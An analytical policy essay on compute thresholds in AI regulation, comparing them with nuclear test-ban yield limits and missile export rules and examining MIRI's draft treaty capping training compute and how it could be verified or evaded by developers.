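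Hooker's point about forecasting is a serious problem for any rule that treats a number of operations as the point where danger begins. It matters much less for a filter, which assumes only that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs. In 2024, Transformer could reasonably say that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That assumption is less safe now. Epoch AI noted that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and according to McCandlish, some Claude models reached the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. A filter set at 10^26 can therefore miss some frontier models at release, as well as later models that match them with less compute.

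### The largest developers gain as well

Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper hardware and better methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money. A company that spends a hundred times more than its rivals still does so after everyone's methods improve, so it keeps its lead and will usually be the first to reach new abilities, including dangerous ones.

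Some evidence suggests that better algorithms save the largest share of compute in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older language-model designs with the transformer, the design behind today's models. The total saving in compute was about eightfold at the performance a transformer reaches with 10^15 operations. The saving grew quickly with scale, and extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives more than 20,000-fold, though no experiment went beyond 10^18. This agrees with Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which found that some advances help only at large scale.

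A compute threshold can therefore still identify the leading developers long after it stops corresponding to any particular level of danger. Anthropic, for instance, spends enough on computing that it has probably trained at least one of its larger models with more than 10^26 operations.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". When a large developer finds a dangerous ability, the government has time to prepare defences before others can build models with the same ability. For example, it could use the new model to find and repair software flaws that weaker models might later exploit. If its own budget doesn't grow, a rival with a tenth of the compute needs about two years to catch up at the threefold rate and ten months at the 16-fold rate. The government loses this time if the developer releases the model's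 weights or someone steals them.

The leaders' advantage also stops mattering for an ability that has a ceiling, once followers reach it. Handwriting recognition has been above 99% accurate for two decades, and extra compute adds nothing of value. If designing a certain weapon is like this, a follower who reaches the ceiling is as dangerous as the leader, and a threshold that covers only the leader misses the follower.

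### Lowering the number

The most direct remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve, dividing it by g every year to keep it at a constant level of capability. Starting from 10^26, the threshold after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25 at the threefold rate, 2.8 × 10^24 at the sixfold rate and 3.9 × 10^23 at the 16-fold rate. The highest of these is almost thirty times the lowest, so a threshold that falls at a rate fixed in law could be badly wrong within two years.

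A yearly formula also assumes steady progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that one change, the move to the transformer, accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. If progress comes mostly in rare jumps, a formula will lower the threshold too much in quiet years and too little after a breakthrough. A regulator who reviews the evidence each year can adjust the threshold for these jumps, but only after they happen.

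Lowering the threshold also subjects many more developers to it. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, renting the chips for a run of 10^24 operations costs about $700,000, which many universities and start-ups could afford. Heim and Koessler therefore see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models above it are harmless and the cost of overseeing a growing number of small developers. If society has learned to defend itself against an ability, there is also less reason to track every model that has it.

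### Relative thresholds

Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically. The EU already does this with poverty. It counts people as at risk if their income is below 60% of the median, so the line rises as incomes do. For AI, she suggests examining the top 5 to 10% of models released each year, ranked by an index of several measures against models of the same kind, such as biology models. This would give regulators a predictable amount of work and ensure they always had some current models to examine.

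The number of models a percentage threshold covers depends on what regulators count as a model. Five per cent of 200 releases is ten models, but if companies also publish 1,800 small fine-tuned versions, five per cent is 100. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because they cannot know before training whether a model will rank in the top 5% for the year.

Regulators could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. They would need only one figure, though the leading companies now keep it secret. The rule would exempt older models that had not become any safer. If the largest run were 5 × 10^26 operations, a model trained with 10^26 would be covered. After the record rose to 2.5 × 10^27, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 and the same model would be exempt. A rising threshold makes sense for duties aimed at new and untested abilities. For an ability that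 is dangerous in anyone's hands, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, but this rule would raise it.

### Counting effective compute

A law could also set its threshold in effective compute, which Heim and Koessler consider a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. If the regulator publishes one multiplier for the whole industry, this is equivalent to lowering the number by formula and has the same problem with uncertain rates. For a model trained with 10^24 operations two years after the reference date, the multiplier would be nine at the threefold rate and 256 at the 16-fold rate. Its effective compute would be either 9 × 10^24, just under the EU figure, or 2.6 × 10^26, well over the American one.

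A separate multiplier for each developer would be more accurate, since some companies have much better methods than others. But a regulator would have to work out each multiplier from the company's most secret techniques, or from how well its models perform for their compute. The second approach is effectively a capability test, so it is simpler to use the test result directly.

### Adding capability tests

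Capability tests remain useful as algorithms improve, but they come too late to replace a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest combining compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, and with the number of users to identify the most widely used ones.

Some versions of SB 1047 took a similar approach by also covering models about as capable as those above the compute threshold. Transformer called this "a bit of a fudge" but necessary in a fast-moving industry. A developer below the threshold would have to find out whether its model was capable enough to be covered, which brings back some of the testing costs that the threshold was meant to avoid. The cost would be manageable if the law limited the duty to models that scored close to the frontier on cheap public benchmarks, which most developers run anyway. Below the threshold, only those models would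 then need the stricter tests for hacking or weapons knowledge that apply to models above it.

Such tests should also specify how much inference compute the model may use. A model that fails a hacking test with one short attempt at each task can pass with a hundred long attempts, which an attacker with enough money will give it.

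## Older arms agreements that rest on a number

Arms control offers precedents for a legal limit stated as a number. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy that a thousand tons of TNT releases, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. Since 1987 a group of governments has restricted exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

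### Yield or seismic magnitude

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1974 the Soviet Union proposed banning underground tests too, but the United States wanted to keep testing and doubted that it could verify a complete ban. The two governments agreed instead to limit the size of each test in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

American officials considered two units for the limit. One was seismic magnitude, which measures the strength of an explosion's signal at distant monitoring stations. In June 1974 the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the warheads, proposed a threshold of magnitude 5.8, according to *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974). Stations could measure magnitude directly, but it was a poor guide to the size of the bomb. In *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, a memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Lodal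 and Sonnenfeldt noted that a limit of 4.5 would allow about 5 kilotons in hard rock and 50 in soft rock. A country could also test a bigger weapon without exceeding the limit by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the signal.

The other unit was the yield itself. *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974) records that President Nixon accepted a yield limit on condition that the Soviets supplied geological information and tested only at specific sites. Each side would still have to estimate the other's yields from seismic signals, but muffling a test above the limit would no longer make it legal.

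### How the limit came to be 150

Accounts differ on how negotiators arrived at the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons. Graves, a US general who worked on the treaty, recalled an initial proposal of 50 kilotons, which tripled after the weapons laboratories objected. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on 150. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007) repeats a story he heard from a former Kissinger aide, in which the US military wanted 600, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister agreed on 200, and Nixon then asked for 150.

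The records from 1974 are better evidence. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, from shortly before the summit, Kissinger says that the United States wants at least 100 kilotons and has set the figure "for now" at 150. Schlesinger replies that the difference between 75 and 150 is not very great and that a lower limit might even help the United States. His remarks are hard to reconcile with the story that he insisted on 150, though he may have changed his mind later. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit shows the Americans proposing 150 and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepting it as "a big concession".

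None of these accounts claims that a test becomes dangerous at 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine think the figure appealed mainly because it barely affected the US weapons programme. Larger tests in Nevada were damaging buildings in Las Vegas, and testing in Alaska was politically difficult, while the Soviets had an isolated Arctic island. The Americans therefore gave up little by accepting a cap, which also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Measurement error limited how high the figure could go. Kissinger told the council that a threshold of 500 kilotons would be essentially meaningless if estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

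The treaty also left time to finish larger tests before the limit took effect in spring 1976. In 1987 the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory testified that tests in this period had supplied the data for the MX and Trident II missile warheads. The 1974 memo had described a threshold ban as "essentially a cosmetic agreement". The test limit, like the American AI threshold of 10^26 operations, was chosen with existing programmes in mind, but it allowed the next generation of warheads, while the AI threshold was meant to cover future models.

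The Soviets also used nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals and putting out oil-well fires, and any of these could have served as a disguised weapons test. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each civilian explosion. Negotiators classified explosions by location so that they would not have to judge a country's intentions. An explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and one anywhere else counted as peaceful, according to *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* by Edward Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation.

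### Estimating a yield from seismic waves

Explosions of this size show up on seismic stations around the world, so the difficulty was in estimating their yield. Analysts began with the first waves to arrive, called P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound does:

magnitude = log(amplitude ÷ period) + distance correction

The amplitude is the height of the wave on the recording, and the period is the duration of one cycle. After averaging the results from many stations, analysts converted the magnitude into a yield:

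magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

The values of A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, whose yields the United States knew. The site correction was necessary because hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. Without the correction, a Soviet test would look larger than it was. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

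In 1974 American analysts considered their estimates accurate to within a factor of two. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300, and just over half between 118 and 190. Part of this error was random and part came from uncertainty about the site correction. Analysts could reduce the random part by combining independent kinds of wave:

combined factor = K^(1/√Z)

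K is the uncertainty factor of each method and Z is the number of methods. Two methods that are each accurate to a factor of two give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. The site error doesn't shrink this way because it shifts every estimate in the same direction. The Americans needed the true yields of some Soviet tests to remove it.

### The accusations of cheating

The treaty provided for that exchange of data, but only after ratification. The US Senate did not approve the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. Both countries announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit anyway, and they observed it for years, but they did not exchange the data needed to check compliance until 1988.

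In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the claims. The centre's scientific reviewers agreed the next year that the estimates needed a site correction, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested. The smaller correction made analysts less likely to miss a violation but more likely to see one where none had happened.

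From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, as did critics outside government, including the Heritage Foundation in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance of five such tests all measuring 150 or less was below one in 100 million. A government planning to cheat could not know in advance which way the error would go.

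Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that helped set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the article argues for a complete test ban. But Ifft, who negotiated for the US government, agrees on the main technical point. British seismologists had corrected more fully for the Soviet geology and estimated lower yields, and experts eventually accepted their estimates as better. Ifft adds that it is still unknown whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident.

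Accidental breaches were likely because designers could not predict yields exactly. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, according to FAS's history, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The United States still decided to test at design yields of up to 150 kilotons, the treaty's limit, according to the State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*.

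### The protocol of 1990

President Reagan wanted a new method of measuring yield before ratifying the treaty. The method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing indicated the yield. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3. Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismic methods could do about as well with calibration and stations inside the Soviet Union, and that CORRTEX had its own weaknesses. At a depth of about 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable would change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

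The two countries tried the method on each other's tests in 1988. At the American test, in Nevada, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit, but the US government insisted that the test had complied. American officials had dismissed distant seismic stations as unreliable, but according to the Soviet news agency TASS, such stations in the Soviet Union measured 140 kilotons.

The final protocol, agreed in June 1990, combined the methods. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield with a cable in a nearby hole. It could send inspectors to tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. It could also take readings from three seismic stations in the testing country. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after the signing. The Soviets monitored two American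 tests under the new rules before US testing stopped in 1992. The Americans never monitored a Soviet test because the Soviet Union had stopped testing.

The treaty's opponents and supporters both used verification for other purposes. Many officials in the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a complete test ban, and the long argument about measuring large tests delayed one. Carter had withdrawn the treaty from the Senate because he feared that ratifying it would hinder a complete ban. A better measuring instrument in 1976 would have removed one excuse, but probably wouldn't have settled the dispute.

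### Missiles: 300 km and 500 kg

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a non-binding understanding that began in 1987 among seven Western industrial countries. Its members agreed to apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of any missile or drone able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The payload figure represented the weight of a relatively crude nuclear warhead that a country new to nuclear weapons might build, and the range figure represented the distances that would matter in a regional war.

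The Missile Technology Control Regime sets its main threshold at a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range, but a missile flies farther with a lighter payload. The Soviet Scud-B carried roughly a tonne for 300 km, and Iraq extended its range to about 600 km by halving the warhead and adding fuel. The regime therefore tells exporters to consider what a missile could do if its user traded payload for range. When China sold Pakistan its M-11, which carried about 800 kg for a little under 300 km, the United States argued that the missile could exceed the threshold with a 500 kg payload. In 1994 China accepted that a missile's "inherent" capability should decide whether it meets the threshold. Russia's export version of the Iskander has an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just below both figures.

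The 500 kg payload figure also became less useful as warhead design improved, because more advanced nuclear warheads can weigh much less. Chemical and biological warheads can too. In the early 1990s the members extended the regime to cover missiles for chemical and biological weapons. They also added weaker controls on systems with a range of 300 km and smaller payloads.

Drones caused the opposite problem. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry well over a tonne for more than 1,000 km, so the presumption of denial applied to it as it would to a ballistic missile, although its buyers wanted it for surveillance and strikes with small conventional weapons. China, which never joined the regime, sold armed drones to several countries that could not easily buy American ones. The United States asked the other members to relax the rule for slow drones, but they did not reach the necessary consensus.

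In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would unilaterally treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they were in the less restricted category. This lifted the presumption of denial for the Reaper but kept it for most cruise missiles. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said that it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft. The figures of 300 km and 500 kg stayed in the text throughout, but one government could change their effect because the regime depends on each member's own export decisions.

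### Autonomous weapons: talks without a number

Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In 2019 they endorsed the principles that the laws of war apply to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. After more than a decade of meetings, they had not agreed on a definition of autonomy or of adequate human control.

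The proposed definitions of autonomous weapons cover very different systems. The US Defense Department includes any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. China proposed in 2018 to count only weapons that meet several criteria at once, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn and expand their abilities in use. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles an area and dives at radars it detects, fits the American definition but not the Chinese one, because it does not learn.

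The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended limits on how long autonomous weapons operate and over how large an area. Numerical limits could settle some questions about compliance. For example, if a treaty banned weapons from searching for targets for more than 30 minutes after launch, a Harpy that circled for hours would clearly break the rule.

But a time limit would leave the harder questions open. A weapon can hit the wrong people within ten minutes. A person who approves each strike after a few seconds' thought satisfies a rule requiring human approval but exercises little control. That rule would also be hard to verify, since a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one that looks the same from outside. Some military powers also do not want a binding treaty. As Timerbaev describes, the 1974 negotiators could print the finished treaty with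 a blank space for the yield because both sides had already agreed to limit explosions, whereas the negotiators in Geneva disagree about what to limit.

### What goes in and what comes out

AI thresholds look more like the test ban than the Geneva talks, because a company can calculate the figure. But a kiloton and an operation measure different kinds of things. The test ban limited yield, which is the size of the explosion, and better warhead design doesn't weaken that limit. Graves explained that designers who were free to test might get the same yield from half the weight of warhead. A limit on weight would therefore have allowed larger explosions as designs improved.

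A count of training operations is closer to the weight. It measures what a developer puts in, and the same amount of compute yields more capability as algorithms improve. More accurate measurement cannot solve this. The Americans could reduce their errors in measuring Soviet tests with calibration and better instruments, but a regulator that knows a model's training compute exactly still has to work out what the model can do.

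The Missile Technology Control Regime sets thresholds for range and payload, which are properties of the missile itself. But the 500 kg payload threshold was also a proxy for a warhead of a certain sophistication, and it became less accurate as warheads got lighter.

Yield was also an imperfect measure of military strength. More accurate missiles needed smaller warheads, and designers got better at predicting large explosions from small tests. Van der Vink and Paine say that both changes made high-yield tests less important, so the treaty's 150-kiloton limit became less of a restraint over time. A compute threshold can become less useful in the same way, for instance if AI companies gain more from inference than from larger training runs.

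### The comparison with AI

Some researchers find the nuclear precedent encouraging. Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), concluded that governments could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI agreement to levels they had managed in nuclear arms control. That would take preparation, including ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets and an early, incomplete verification system that governments could expand quickly. The test ban supports the advice to prepare, since its measuring system came 14 years after its limit took effect. But Baker's argument covers only whether inspectors can check a rule, and the rule may still limit the wrong thing.

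In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas argued that shared norms and organised groups of experts had helped to control nuclear weapons and could help with AI. But he warned that promises of meaningful human control would be largely inadequate, because complex military AI systems would remain prone to accidents.

Others reject the analogy with weapons altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity, which have many uses and are not weapons in themselves. This objection matters more for a ban on large training runs than for a reporting duty, which leaves civilian uses alone. The closest parallel under the test ban was peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States had almost given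 up on them by 1974 and the Soviet programme ended in 1988, so neither country gave up much by limiting their size. Leading AI companies earn billions of dollars from the same models that worry governments, so a cap on training would cost them far more.

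## Draft AI treaties built on compute limits

No government has signed a treaty that caps training compute, but several groups outside government have drafted one. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, with a commentary on each article. The treaty would ban building artificial superintelligence, which the team defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The team believes that companies are on course to build one before anybody knows how to control it, and would hold development back until researchers do, possibly for decades.

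The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Ban, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
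| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Ban |

Before a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to give the technical body access to its training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. For example, a French university that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 operations, which would cost about $35,000 in chip rental at Heim and Koessler's price, would need the consent of both governments. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

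The limit of 10^23 operations deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many of those were open-weight. Governments cannot recall them, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications. The limit is tight for the biggest models, since fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B at the usual 1% of its original compute would take 3.8 × 10^23 operations, almost four times what the treaty would allow. The hospital software company in the earlier example would use only 6 × 10^21 operations and would not have to report. As worded, the limit applies to each run, so a developer could do several runs in a row, each just below it. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones, but developers would not have to report a series of runs below 10^22 to them.

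The draft also specifies how to count operations in different number formats, which the laws leave open. The developer must use either the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Switching to faster 8-bit arithmetic therefore wouldn't lower the count.

Under a separate hardware limit, any group of linked or neighbouring chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. At 50% utilisation in the 8-bit format, 16 of them would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

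### Why the figures are so low

The cap of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Some models that anyone could download in 2025 were trained with more compute than that, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for the thresholds. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or a model that can do AI research without people. Scaling laws can't predict this, partly because they assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It doesn't think the frontier models of 2025 were dangerous enough to justify the treaty on their own,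 but it wants the thresholds set below the compute used to train them, as a safety margin. This is partly because AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological weapons.

The margin also has to cover the time before a treaty takes effect, which MIRI guesses will be one to two years. If methods improve threefold a year, a model trained with 10^24 operations when the treaty takes effect would match one trained with 3 to 9 × 10^24 operations in 2025. That range includes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, so the cap might only limit new models to about their level.

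This reasoning supports a low cap, but someone who accepted all of it could choose 10^23 instead of 10^24. MIRI calls its figures a best guess and describes the cap as a gamble that 10^24 operations will not be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. The main disagreement is about how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. People who put the chance much lower will focus mostly on a drawback that MIRI acknowledges, which is that a cap below what safety requires would forgo a great deal of useful AI.

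The director-general could change the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it by consensus, so either the United States or China could restore the old limits by withholding approval. A government would have the strongest motive to do so when its companies had just found a more efficient training method, which is also when the limits would most need to be lowered.

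### Other proposals with a number

Two years before MIRI's draft, Miotti and Wasil proposed the same cap of 10^24 operations in *Taking control* (2023). Only one international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, could develop models above the cap, and it would update the cap as methods improved. A related treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), adds a lower "danger threshold" above which each country would have to regulate developers. MIRI's cap allows more capable models than the 2023 cap did, because training methods improved between the two proposals. At the threefold yearly rate, training with 10^24 operations in late 2025 produced a model about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 two years earlier.

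*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes two limits in Bilge's plan. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and development above 2.5 × 10^25 would stop until adequate safety measures existed. The European Commission uses 10^23 to identify ordinary general-purpose models, so under Bilge's lower limit only one institution could develop most new general-purpose models. MIRI's draft has no such laboratory at the start, although a globally monitored project might be one of the conditions for lifting its ban.

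*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a hard cap on total compute and a limit on the rate of computation. It counts total compute more strictly than any law does, by including all the compute that went into a model, traced backwards. A developer that trains on text written by another model would have to add the compute used to write the text and to train that other model. The tracing stops only where a person has made a significant change to the material.

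This would close the distillation gap in the European rules, since a small model's total would include the compute used to train the large model it learned from. It would also be very hard to apply, because a company that trains on web pages rarely knows which of them were written by a model, let alone how much compute went into that model.

### Checking a declared run

If a company tells inspectors that it will train one model with 10^24 operations, using 1,000 H100s for 100 days, the inspectors can check the figure in two ways. They can estimate how many operations the run should take from the model's parameters and training tokens, and how many the site could perform from its chips and hours. At 35% utilisation, 1,000 chips can perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, three times the declared total. The inspectors would then have to find out what the chips did with the rest of their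 time, such as serving users, standing idle or training a second model.

The MIRI draft starts with an inventory of chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' types, numbers and locations, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

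New chips are easier to count than old ones because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't ignore chips already sold, even if new chips soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

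Electricity use and heat help inspectors find large sites and estimate roughly how busy they are, but not determine what the chips are computing. For that, inspectors need the training records. With the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training, they could in principle rerun a short stretch of training from one saved copy and check whether it produces the next.

| Method | What it can establish | Does it work today? |
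|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | How much computing power a country admits to having | Governments could require them now, but could miss small clusters |
| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Yes, if the host country allows access |
| Power use and satellite images | Where large sites are | Probably, down to about 10,000 H100s |
| Training records | Whether a declared run matches its description | Partly, for developers that cooperate |
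| Mechanisms built into chips | What a chip is doing, without a visit | No |

Scher and colleagues made the estimate for power and satellite images, and they do not describe testing it. For mechanisms built into chips, they rely on a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years of development before the mechanisms could resist covert tampering by a capable state. By late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Until such chips exist, they see no workable alternative to physical access, short of destroying the existing chips.

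Inspectors could check much of a declared run now if governments let them in. That would improve on the domestic laws, which rely on companies' own figures. Undeclared runs are harder to police because inspectors have to find the site, and a lower cap means they have to look for smaller sites.

### Finding a small run

In the earlier hardware example, reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days took about 33,500 H100s, so reaching 10^24 in the same time would take about 335. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, the larger site needs about 47 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. The smaller one needs less than half a megawatt, an amount many commercial buildings use. At the 2025 price, 335 chips cost about $10 million. With MIRI's more favourable assumptions about utilisation and number format, 117 chips would be enough.

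Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A run at the treaty's cap therefore falls in the range where they are least confident. If a country had a million H100s and its register missed only one in a thousand, the unregistered chips could complete three such runs every 100 days.

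A developer could also spread the work over chips the treaty exempts. Twenty-one exempt clusters of 16 H100s have enough chips for the run. Linking them to train one model would be illegal, because the draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster, but enforcement would depend on someone detecting the link. Under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to watch chip sales. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, and it gave this problem little weight when it chose the figures.

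A low compute cap may leave room for inspectors to miss some small runs if dangerous models require far more compute than the cap allows. A secret site with slightly fewer than 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, 30 times the legal limit. If intelligence agencies could reliably find any larger site, they could rule out secret runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days, although a site just under that size could reach 10^26 in a year. For smaller sites, the treaty would depend on domestic inspectors, whistleblowers and the risk of being caught.

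The margin helps only if dangerous models need far more than 10^24 operations. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's explanation thought 10^20 might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many in a little over a day at peak speed. The commenter concluded that no treaty could enforce such a limit and that governments should make a plan that doesn't depend on one.

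### When better algorithms shrink the run

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, one that takes 10^24 operations today will take 10^24 ÷ 3^5, or about 4 × 10^21, in five years. Training runs for it would fall below the treaty's monitored band after a little over four years, and by the fifth year an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could do such a run in about three days. At the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, the runs would fall below the band in 20 months.

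Developers who obeyed the treaty would also be able to train more capable models over time. After five years, a legal run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations now. A treaty that relied only on a fixed compute limit would therefore eventually permit models as capable as those it was written to prevent.

**Lowering the cap.** The technical body could reduce the limits every year, as *Taking control* also recommends. To hold capability constant at the threefold rate, it would also have to shrink the exempt cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after three years the limit would cover anyone with about two to six ordinary PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments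 could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Falling limits would also cover more harmless research every year, and both governments would have to agree after each change.

MIRI's preferred way to keep a compute threshold useful for longer is to restrict research on algorithms. If restrictions halved the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1. The treaty would ban research that advances frontier AI and confine monitored runs to methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues also worry about new kinds of AI that need far less compute and about sudden jumps such as the move to the transformer, which they credit with a 7.2-fold saving. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research,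 few enough for intelligence agencies to monitor using interviews and whistleblowers.

They also concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Researchers can develop ideas without a data centre, and could legally test small ones on 16 chips. It would be hard to write a rule that stopped better training methods for general models but allowed them for medical ones, because the same method often works for both. Tracking thousands of scientists would also give governments powers that they could abuse. If AI systems become able to do the research, counting the qualified people will no longer help much.

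**Limiting chips and total compute.** A treaty could also limit the hardware available for all purposes. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile them, leave the treaty and train a dangerous model before others could react. Aguirre's rate limit would have a similar effect. Unlike a cap on training runs, such rules cover inference as well as training. The objection is that chips have many uses, so most of the cost would fall on companies running models that the treaty allows, and that a fixed stock of chips could still do more as algorithms improved.

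Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chip industry, so that a country that left the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild it. They chose instead to let monitored chips keep running existing models, because they wanted a treaty that governments might accept. Their draft combines several measures, which makes it more robust than a compute threshold alone but much harder to negotiate.

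### Capability limits and pacing

Aguirre makes the strongest case for a numerical limit, arguing that a limit between rivals must be hard and unambiguous to be verified and enforced. He thinks limiting what complex software can do worldwide looks nearly impossible, whereas advanced AI has so far needed a huge amount of compute, which is much easier to control. He accepts that a compute cap might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly but settles for limiting compute, because a capability test comes too late.

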